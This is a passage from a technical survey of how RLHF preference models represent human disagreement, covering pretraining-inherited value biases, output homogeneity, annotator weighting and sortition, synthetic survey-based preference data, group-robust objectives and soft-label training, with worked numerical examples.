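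Elle also tried to change the models' opinions through the prompt. Some prompts described a person briefly, some told the model to answer as a member of a group, and some added a survey question about the group's trait, with its answer. The effects were very small, and most models matched the target group better without the extra text. So telling one of these preference models who is asking would not have given it a usable estimate of that person's preferences.

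Language models respond more to such prompts, but not always accurately. In Meister and colleagues' book data, models simulating Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, while real Democrats chose that answer 12% of the time. The stereotype weakened when the prompt also included the group's answers to five similar questions.

### Annotators or pretraining

When several preference models lean the same way, the lean may come from their annotators or from earlier training, since developers usually build a preference model from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original model's influence remains in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

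Researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each preference model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then used word lists from psychology to compare the scores for words about agency, or individual achievement (such as "success"), and communion, or relationships (such as "friends"). Among ten leading preference models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and communion words lower. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored "Love" highest and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest.

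The same difference appeared in the probabilities of the original language models, before they were trained into preference models. To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own preference models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference between the two shrank early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, the difference largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more.

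Bai and colleagues' main dataset and Community Alignment both exceed that level, but training on either might still not erase inherited values. Models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both others after training on 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma preference models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

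These experiments show that pretraining can cause differences between preference models even when the annotators' choices are the same. They don't explain Elle's finding that models are similar, which could result from similar pretraining text or similar annotator pools. Christian and colleagues also studied mostly one-word answers and two kinds of values, which is quite different from an opinion survey. Measuring the annotators' influence would require the reverse experiment, with one base model and several annotator pools.

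Recruiting a representative pool of annotators may not be enough to make a preference model match the spread of human views. If the dataset is small, the model's values on matters the annotators rarely judged will come largely from its base model's training text.

### Where people agree and where they don't

A preference model's leanings matter because they affect a language model's answers. The comparison in which only 41% of people scored within or beyond the models' range on two value dimensions covered everyday prompts. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader range of questions. It measured how well 45 models predicted the spread of people's answers in 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests.

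Their score compares a model with one that gives equal shares to every answer:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, equal shares))

TV is the total variation distance. On the education question, the invented model that answers "top priority" 74% of the time would score 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.38) = 47, and the one that always gives that answer would score −21. (The benchmark itself divides by an average over each dataset, which avoids division by zero when people are evenly split.)

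The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41, and ten models did worse than a guess that gave every answer an equal share. Larger models scored higher, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. Accuracy fell when models predicted a particular group's answers, by 10 points on average for groups defined by religious practice and by about 1 point for men or women. The researchers chose those questions because groups differed on them, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

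Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how divided people were. They measured division by entropy, scaled so that an even split is 1 however many answers there are. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided questions. With two answers, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76–24. The education question, at 0.74, is just below that level.

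Across the bins of questions, the correlation between entropy and gain was −0.94. A further analysis found that tuning directly raised the average score by 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but lowered it by 1.7 points by narrowing the predicted distributions. Tuning therefore helped on average, and the harm was concentrated in the questions that divide people.

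Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for the base models but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because each kind did best that way. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the method. Asking for percentages also favours the tuned models. If the researchers had counted the answers that tuned models actually give, the loss on divided questions would probably have started earlier. As with the calibration results for Gemma and Qwen, preference training may explain only part of the effect.

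### Open-ended requests

Surveys offer a fixed list of answers, but people more often ask models for a story, a slogan or some ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations for their Infinity-Chat dataset. For 100 of these requests, they generated 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, and they analysed 25 of the models in detail.

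The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Sometimes different models used identical wording. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

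Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers make models look more uniform than they are. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, only 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Using the original answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even pairs with clearly different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8. That share is two to three times as high, and the excess remains unexplained, but much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question.

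The best-known example partly holds up. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80% of their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have made this comparison since Heraclitus. Neither study had human answers to compare with the models' answers.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, did have them. They gave people and five open tuned models three tasks: listing unusual uses for an object, naming unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human answer as covered if at least one model answer came close to it in meaning, and used a second group of people, equally large, as the benchmark:

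| Task | Five models, standard randomness | Second group of people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 50% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 55% | 89% |
| Fan fiction | 53% | 89% |

The models' coverage fell to between 21% and 40% when the sampling was less random. Combining the answers of all the models still left coverage below the human level, because each additional model mostly covered the same ground as the others. The models were especially likely to miss unusual human answers. In the fan fiction, they covered passages with familiar characters and settings more often than passages in fragmentary prose or with characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

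This is better evidence that models are narrower than people, at least for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. But Yang and colleagues didn't test any base models, so the result doesn't show how much of the narrowing comes from preference training. Tuning also doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models give more varied answers than the human ones they are meant to match.

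### How a preference model could make answers uniform

Jiang and colleagues also studied the preference models that might cause the sameness. They collected 25 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers to 50 of their requests. They also asked 25 people which answer they preferred in each of 500 pairs. With this many judgements per item, disagreement is unusually easy to see.

The researchers then compared people's average ratings with the scores given by six leading preference models and by language models acting as judges. The preference models' scores tracked the human averages less well for answers that people rated about equally good or disagreed on.

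Part of this drop would occur even if the preference models were just as accurate in both cases. Suppose a preference model's scores equal the average human rating plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the average ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation is 0.71. Among answers of similar quality, where the average ratings might have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.32, although the errors are the same size. Disagreement has a similar effect, because the answers that divide raters most have ratings spread nearly evenly from 1 to 5, which puts all their averages close to 3.

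Jiang and colleagues describe the preference models as less well calibrated on these answers, but they measured correlation, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Tripling every score ruins a model's calibration without changing its correlation or accuracy. If people are evenly split on every pair, a perfectly calibrated model predicts 50% for each, so its score differences are all zero and can't correlate with anything.

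The variety of a tuned model's answers depends mostly on the size of the differences between the preference model's scores. Suppose people like two slogans equally, but the preference model scores one of them 0.3 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a small error: the model predicts that people will prefer that slogan 57% of the time instead of 50%. But tuning with β at 0.1 magnifies the error, so a language model that initially gave both slogans equally often ends up giving the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. If several developers' preference models make the same small error, perhaps because they share training data or a base model, their language models will converge on the same slogan.

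Annotators may push in the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports earlier evidence that people tend to favour answers that a base model already considers likely, even among equally correct ones. A preference model that predicts such choices perfectly will learn this taste for the typical, and more data won't remove it. The usual tuning objective shows what follows. If a score includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, then

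tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a model initially compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, to a thief in 20% and to a weaver in 20%. When α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the river's share rises to 82%. When α is three times β, it rises to 98%.

When a language model acts as the judge, its preferences may come from pretraining instead. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable writing when judging. This fits Christian and colleagues' findings on inherited values.

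All of these mechanisms are plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not tune a model on the scores they studied, so they haven't shown that the preference models caused the similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some variety is easy to recover. Prompts that asked for something fresh reduced the most common idea's share of answers with an identifiable idea from 48% to about 35%, but they did not reliably increase the number of different ideas. Another approach is to train several preference models that together reproduce the vote shares, so that training doesn't depend on a single set of scores.

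### Whether outputs should mirror a population

The case for having models mirror the spread of human views starts with how many people they advise. One adviser who always recommends a firm yolk does no harm, but a model that gives the same advice to a billion people can make the alternative hard to find. If the model gave each answer about as often as people do, less common tastes would stay visible, and the developer would not have to choose which taste to favor.

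Some uses require a model to mirror a population's opinions. Social scientists use models to test surveys before paying for real respondents, and Jo suggests that a well-matched model could help forecast a ballot measure. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that models used in these ways should often aim to reproduce the population's spread of opinions rather than give one representative answer. Its method asks a model to answer from many demographic perspectives and weights the answers by each group's share of the population.

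Training can bring a model's answers closer to the spread of human views. Jo fine-tuned a small Llama model on the percentages from Pew surveys, and the average Wasserstein distance on new questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Using a single temperature for all questions instead lowered it to 0.17. But when Jo trained the same kind of model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it became somewhat worse at creative writing, so training a model to match people on one task can reduce its performance on another.

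The clearest objection to mirroring concerns facts. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example that if 10% of people believe the Earth is flat, a model with access to the evidence should not give that belief a 10% probability. Defenders of mirroring can reply that they mean it only for matters of opinion, and few people would count the shape of the Earth as one. This distinction is harder to apply to the education question, because a respondent's answer combines a value judgment about how much priority to give schools with a partly factual judgment about whether more money improves them.

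Another objection is that populations hold harmful views, including prejudices. Elle found that some preference models favoured stereotyped completions of sentences about particular groups. In SimBench, even the best models predicted people's answers very poorly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training is the reason. This is a defect for researchers who want to simulate a population, but developers whose models talk to the public may have intended it.

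A developer could exclude harmful answers first and match the population only among the rest. This is probably the best reply available, but it loses part of the appeal of matching the population, because someone has to decide which views to exclude. If a majority holds an excluded view, the model no longer mirrors the majority.

On contested political issues, a model can match the spread of opinion in a population and still show each user only one view. Suppose a population is split 60–40 on whether to ban a practice, and a model gives each opinion in the same proportion. Two neighbours who ask the same question may then get opposite opinions by chance, and neither learns that the other view exists.

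Ziems and colleagues describe two alternatives. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views in one answer, and a steerable model adopts a particular perspective when the situation calls for it. Either seems better suited to politics than a random draw, although with the first, someone must still judge which views are reasonable. A model can also report how opinion divides. Meister and colleagues' results suggest that this is more achievable, since models describe a population's views more accurately than they reproduce them.

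The objections are much weaker for eggs, slogans and metaphors. A model misleads nobody by sometimes suggesting a runny yolk, and a user who dislikes that can ask for another suggestion. Choosing which population to match is harder. Pew's percentages describe Americans, so a model that reproduced them exactly could still be a poor match for users in India or Brazil.

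## Correcting an annotator pool that does not match the population

Once a developer has chosen a target population, the annotator pool will seldom match it. The usual remedy among pollsters is post-stratification. They sort respondents into groups whose population shares they know, for example from a census, and give everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

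Suppose a group makes up half of the population but only 20 of the 100 people in a pool. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the other 80 gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In the earlier 80/20 example, these weights move the vote share from 76% to 55%, the true share in the population. A developer can train a preference model towards the weighted share by multiplying the log loss of each choice by the annotator's weight.

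Weighting makes the result noisier, because it now depends heavily on 20 people. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (20 × 2.5² + 80 × 0.625²) = 64

If both groups are evenly split on a pair, the weighted share is as uncertain as one from a random sample of 64 people, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 10 for a random sample of 100. Precision falls quickly as the group gets rarer among the annotators. If only 2 of the 100 annotators belonged to that half of the population, each would have a weight of 25, and the effective sample would be about 8.

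As the number of traits used for weighting grows, there are soon too few annotators to cover every combination. Seven traits with four categories each make 16,384 combinations, and most will have no annotator. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) describes a common solution, multilevel regression and post-stratification. A statistical model estimates how people in each combination would answer, using data from similar people. Pollsters then average the estimates, weighting each by its combination's share of the population. The choice of traits reportedly matters more than the choice of model, and good population figures for those traits can be hard to find.

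### What weighting assumes

Weighting assumes that a group's members in the pool choose as its members outside the pool would. If they don't, the weighted share has a remaining error of

Σ (group's share of the population) × (rate among its annotators − rate among all its members)

In the 80/20 example, 20% of the smaller group's annotators preferred the first answer. Suppose 60% of that group in the population do. The true figure for the public is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. The unweighted figure of 76% was only one point too high, while the weighted figure of 55% is 20 points too low.

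This could easily happen with experience of AI. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT in June 2025, but only about 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used a chat model. If the two figures are comparable, the 50 non-users in a pool of 1,000 crowdworkers would each need a weight of about 13 to represent two thirds of the country, and the effective sample would shrink to 113.

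Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 230 people about the tasks that matter to them. Those who rarely or never used chat models were more than four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among their top three, and 60% more likely to put caregiving there. The researchers recommend giving non-users' annotations more weight and designing tasks and tests with them. Involving non-users in the design matters because weighting can't add prompts that regular users never wrote.

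### Replicating annotations

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) showed in a simulation that weighting can restore calibration when its assumption holds. In PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, the developer multiplies all the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each annotation in the training data that many times.

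The researchers started with 3,000 tweets and 12 real judgements of whether each was offensive. They then simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of people, one less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive and one more likely. The shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. With a shift of 20 points, a tweet that half of the real annotators called offensive would produce these training data:

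| Training data | Annotations per tweet | Expected share of "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 from the lenient type, 6 from the strict type | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 6 lenient, 3 strict | 43% |
| More unbalanced | 9 lenient, 3 strict | 40% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 lenient, 3 strict counted twice | 50% |

Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each version and measured the average gap between its predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. Both unbalanced versions gave larger gaps than the representative data, and the gaps grew as the two types of annotators differed more. The adjusted version gave gaps close to those of the representative one. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was nearly the same for all four versions, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed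 the skewed pool.

PAIR did not improve calibration for hate speech, which the annotators saw much less often. The researchers attribute this to its rarity and to the design of the simulation. If 5% of the real annotators saw hate speech in a tweet and the shift was 20 points, the strict type's rate would rise to 25%, but the lenient type's would fall only to zero because a rate can't be negative. The simulated population's rate would be 12.5%, but the error formula compares predictions with the original 5%, so even a model that learned the simulated population perfectly would look miscalibrated. PAIR did seem to help on tweets where 40% to 60% of annotators saw hate speech, which avoid this problem.

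Copying an annotation adds no information, so the 12 annotations per tweet in the adjusted data have an effective size of only 8. The simulation was also an easy case, because a person's type explained all the differences between groups and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used to set the weights are related to how people annotate. This condition may be hard to meet for preference data, since demographic traits explained little about rating style in PRISM.

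### Choosing annotators by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies also start with volunteers who don't match the public. They often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas for traits such as age and education. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to PRISM's annotators. Its lottery draws only from panels that meet the quotas, with odds that give the annotator least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible, then the second least likely, and so on.

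A developer can use the lottery in two ways. A "hard panel" is a single draw, and the model trains only on the choices of the people selected. A "soft panel" keeps everyone and weights each annotator by their chance of selection, π:

loss = Σ π × (annotator's average loss) / Σ π

The formula averages each person's loss first, so someone who made 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who made 10. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft-panel loss equals the average hard-panel loss over all possible draws.

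They set American quotas for seven traits, including religion and marital status, with a tolerance of 10% of each target. The largest panel that could meet them had 145 people. The researchers then tuned Llama models with DPO on four versions of the data:

| Training data | Annotators | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Soft panel | 1,394, weighted | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own representative American sample | 230 | 9,541 |
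| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 |

GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, then ranked the models' answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the hard-panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 62% of the time and the one trained on the American sample 58% of the time. The soft-panel model beat the all-PRISM model only 52% of the time. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models.

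Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring models closer to the public's values, but the 62% result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The soft and hard panels represent the same population on average, so representation alone can't explain why the hard panel did so much better. One possible reason is that all the models received the same number of training steps, which meant about 20 passes over the hard panel's data but only two over all of PRISM. The researchers retrained the hard-panel and American-sample models with fewer steps, so that their weights moved about as far from the starting model as those of the other two. The models ranked in the same order, but the hard-panel model still made about 12 passes over its data. The researchers also drew only one panel, so its success may be partly luck.

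Even the soft panel's small advantage may come partly from counting each person equally, which the all-PRISM model did not do. The hard panel matched American quotas, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. A Briton with the right age, religion and education counted toward the same quota as an American, which again assumes that people who share those traits have similar preferences. The study did not measure calibration.

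### Inferring shares from votes

The methods described so far require information about who the annotators are. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses only pairwise votes. It defines a group as everyone who shares a favourite answer, and the tuned model should give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first.

Votes limit how large each group can be. Everyone who likes an answer best will vote for it against any rival, so the group can't be larger than the answer's lowest vote share. The method uses these limits in place of the unknown group sizes:

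probability of an answer = its lowest vote share / sum of all answers' lowest vote shares

In the earlier colour example, where two people liked red best and three liked blue best, the lowest vote share is 40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green. The method therefore gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching people's first choices. The Bradley–Terry model had scored red highest.

The limits aren't always so informative. Suppose half of the annotators rank a long answer above a medium one and the medium one above a short one, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits evenly, so every answer has a limit of 50% and the model gives each a third of the time, although nobody likes the medium answer best. The votes would look the same if all six rankings were equally common, and then a third each would be right. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method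 based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. With three answers that is two thirds, which is what the supporters of the long and short answers each get here, since their answer appears a third of the time instead of half.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF picked films that beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of votes, but it gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being picked. The proportional method's picks won only 60% of votes, but the worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share. Developers can adjust a setting in the method to get a result between these two. In a test with a small Qwen model and simulated preferences among ten colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share under the proportional method, compared with nothing under DPO.

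The method makes answers proportional to the annotator pool, not to the population. To match the population, a developer would still have to weight the votes first, which requires knowing the annotators' traits.

### The worst-off group and every group

Even a pool weighted to match the population exactly gives a small group little influence. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, ignore population shares and train the model to minimize the largest average loss of any group. When an example from a group produces a high loss, the algorithm raises that group's weight, so later training concentrates on the groups whose preferences the model predicts worst.

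This differs from correcting for group size. In a simulation with two equally large groups, weighting by size changed nothing, while robust training still lowered the worst group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues also tuned Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, telling the model which country each answer came from. Compared with the same training without group weights, the robust version lowered the largest loss and narrowed the gap between countries. The two groups that gained weight appear to be Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five, so a shortage of data can't have been its problem. (The training pairs used each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so they left out disagreement within countries.)

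The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance. It can also waste effort, because some groups are harder to predict than others. If a group splits evenly on every pair, no model can get a log loss below 0.693 on that group. On a second group that splits 90–10, the loss could be as low as 0.325. But as long as the second group's loss is below 0.693, lowering it further doesn't change the largest loss, so training on this objective won't aim to improve that group's predictions.

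Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address this by limiting each group's distortion, which is the average value the group would get from its best fixed mix of answers divided by what it gets from the model. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of the value it would get from that best mix. Their algorithm, published in October 2026, limits distortion for every group on a list at the same time.

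For groups that don't overlap, one could simply train on each separately. But an older woman who works from home belongs to several groups and can receive only one answer. The algorithm keeps a mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes of all the groups a person belongs to. After the person compares two answers, it updates all of those groups' mixes. The final model averages the combinations from all rounds of training. With enough data, the distortion in every group is at most

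(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is 1.08 when b is 1 and 2.07 when b is 4. It rises because, as noted earlier, more consistent choices reveal less about how much people care. The statistical error also shrinks more slowly for small groups. A group a quarter as large as another needs about four times as many annotators in the whole pool to reach the same precision.

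Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from a tasting in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and checked six overlapping groups. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with a method that learned one mix for everybody. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so the single mix was worse than no training for that group, although it did better on average across the whole population. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data, and choosing coffee is much simpler than tuning a language model.

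The different aims can lead to different answers even when a developer knows everyone's preferences exactly. Suppose 70% of a population prefer a firm yolk and 30% a runny one. Everyone values their favourite at 10, a medium yolk at 6 and the remaining option at 0. In the annotator pool, the shares are reversed.

| Aim | What the model recommends | Value to firm-yolk people | Value to runny-yolk people | Population average |
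|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average in the unweighted pool | Always runny | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Highest average after weighting | Always firm | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Proportional to first choices | Firm 70%, runny 30% | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Best for the worst-off group | Always medium | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Each group's own best | Firm or runny, depending on the user | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Weighting more than doubles the average but leaves the runny-yolk people with nothing. Proportional answers give them something but produce a lower average than recommending a medium yolk to everyone. No shared recommendation can achieve the highest average, proportionality and the best result for the worst-off group all at once, so someone has to choose between these aims. Brodkey and colleagues mention a compromise by Latham and Moharrami, who maximise the population's welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum. For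 example, if each group must get at least 3, the best mix here is half firm and half medium, which averages 6.5.

The last row avoids the conflict only because the model has information identifying the user's group. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that services with accounts could get this information from custom instructions or stored memories, but a new user may have neither.

### When nobody from a group is in the pool

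If a group has no annotators, its share of the pool is zero and the weight formula divides by zero. PRISM has no annotators living in India, for example, so weighting cannot recover what people there would have chosen. In *PLURAL* (July 2026), Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues try to fill such gaps with existing data from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers nationally representative samples in 92 countries, interviewed mostly face to face.

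The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching national proportions for sex, age and education. They kept only questions about how people ought to live, such as which qualities parents should encourage in children. They then gave a language model a respondent's demographic profile and answers to a set of related questions. The model wrote an everyday request with two replies, one in line with the respondent's answers and one against them. A second step expanded the replies to the length of a typical chatbot answer. This process produced about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs.

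Agarwal and colleagues tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas linked to GLOBE, an older study that scored societies on nine cultural dimensions. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers measured the error as the distance between each copy's average scores and its country's GLOBE scores. Tuning reduced this error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), while naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by at most 6.3%. In a separate test for India, tuning on data from invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, and tuning on the same amount of survey-based PLURAL data reduced it by 18.1%, so the survey answers seem to contribute real information.

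The researchers also asked participants in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. Participants chose the PLURAL model's answer over the untuned model's 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone (58%) could be due to chance. They chose it over the answer from a model trained on Community Alignment 57% of the time, which was not clearly better than chance. These percentages probably overstate the difference in everyday use, because the test used the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most. The researchers couldn't run the test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few people there, so synthetic data is hard to check in places where a shortage of annotators makes it attractive.

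The tuned models still differed from one another much less than the countries do, with only about 18% of the variation between national profiles. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone retained 30%, so DPO seems to cause part of the loss. The GLOBE scores are also an imperfect target because they come from middle managers rather than the general public. None of these tests measured calibration.

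Synthetic respondents can also exaggerate how much background determines opinion. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave two language models descriptions of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with those people's own. The descriptions explained 19% of the variation in the human answers, but 70% to 73% in the models'. PLURAL reduces this risk by using each respondent's actual opinions, but a language model still invents the situation and the wording. *Demographic Pluralism* found that weighting simulated demographic groups equally matched survey results better than weighting them by population, partly because the simulations of larger groups had larger errors.

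A more basic objection is that people do not participate when a model generates their preferences for them. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) summarises an argument by Agnew and colleagues that replacing research participants with language models conflicts with the values of representation and inclusion. They also warn that models preserve the attitudes of the period their training text comes from. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) replies to critics of simulation that only rigorous testing can show how useful it is.

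A simulation can pass tests of accuracy without giving the people it represents a say. PLURAL's respondents agreed to answer a survey about values, but they did not choose between the two replies attributed to them, and they cannot correct a pair that misrepresents them. The dataset also turns every opinion into training material, including the view that men have more right to a job than women, and Agarwal and colleagues leave others to decide what to do with such views. For a country with no annotators, synthetic pairs may still bring a model closer to local values than no data would. They are easier to defend as a temporary measure while a developer recruits people there, who can then judge the results.

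## Preference models that represent disagreement

Weighting, lotteries and synthetic pairs change whose choices a preference model learns from. But even a pool that matches the population exactly will contain people who disagree, and a model that gives each answer a single score can represent little of that disagreement. Researchers have tried to preserve more of it by changing the training labels, by changing what the model predicts, and by replacing the single model with several.

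### Soft labels and margins

The smallest change is to train on the vote share instead of the majority's choice. If a share v of the annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the loss for that pair becomes

loss = −v × log P(A preferred) − (1 − v) × log P(B preferred)

This loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals v. For a pair with ten votes, it also equals the average of the ten losses from counting each vote separately. The method therefore works with existing kinds of models, as long as the dataset keeps all the votes.

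A language model acting as judge can learn to write out the share. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models to do this, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one method, the judge imitated examples that stated the share among ten votes. In the other, it stated a probability p that people prefer answer B, and a single vote then determined its reward:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

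Here y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. Suppose 60% of people prefer B. A judge that states 100% earns 0.60 on average, while one that states 60% earns 0.76, the highest possible average. The judge can therefore learn vote shares from individual votes alone.

Both methods used 50,000 votes, either ten on each of 5,000 pairs or one on each of 50,000. The table gives the squared error against the vote share and the ECE:

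| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, ECE | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Imitation, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reward, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Training on single votes came closest to the vote shares for both models. For Gemma, however, temperature scaling did better than imitation and had the lowest ECE of all. Li and colleagues conclude that a budget is better spent on many pairs with one vote each than on fewer pairs with ten, but the two methods also train the judge differently, so the number of pairs may not explain the result. The votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned simulated disagreement,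 which may be easier to predict than disagreement among people.

A margin is another small change. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept one human choice per pair and had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times to estimate how contested it was. If k of the ten judgements favour one answer, then

margin m = |k − 5| / 5

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. A unanimous pair has a margin of 1 and an evenly split pair has a margin of 0, so training pushes scores further apart on clear pairs than on close ones.

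The margin loss uses the vote share but doesn't train the model to predict quite that share. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer an answer and the ten judgements split 9–1. The loss is then lowest at a score difference of 2.9, a prediction of 95%. For a 60–40 split, it is lowest at a prediction of 61%. The margin barely affects close pairs but makes a fully fitted model overconfident about clearer ones.

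In practice, predictions still improved. Three annotators looked at 150 pairs and estimated how ten people would choose. On the 106 pairs where the prompt had several good answers, the average gap between the model's predictions and these estimates fell from 26 to 23 percentage points. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, the gap hardly changed. The test set is small, and its targets are the annotators' guesses, not actual votes.

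### A range of scores for each answer

Soft labels still produce one score per answer. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda count theorem, the model predicts a range of scores instead. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will prefer A. If A's is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step.

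Annotators don't report a range, so the model has to infer it from how often an answer beats weak and strong rivals. An answer with a narrow range beats nearly all weak rivals and loses to nearly all strong ones. A wide range better fits an answer that beats weak rivals only 60% of the time but beats strong ones 40% of the time.

The ranges also provide a test for hidden context, the influences on a choice that the model doesn't receive. The test uses explained variance:

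r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

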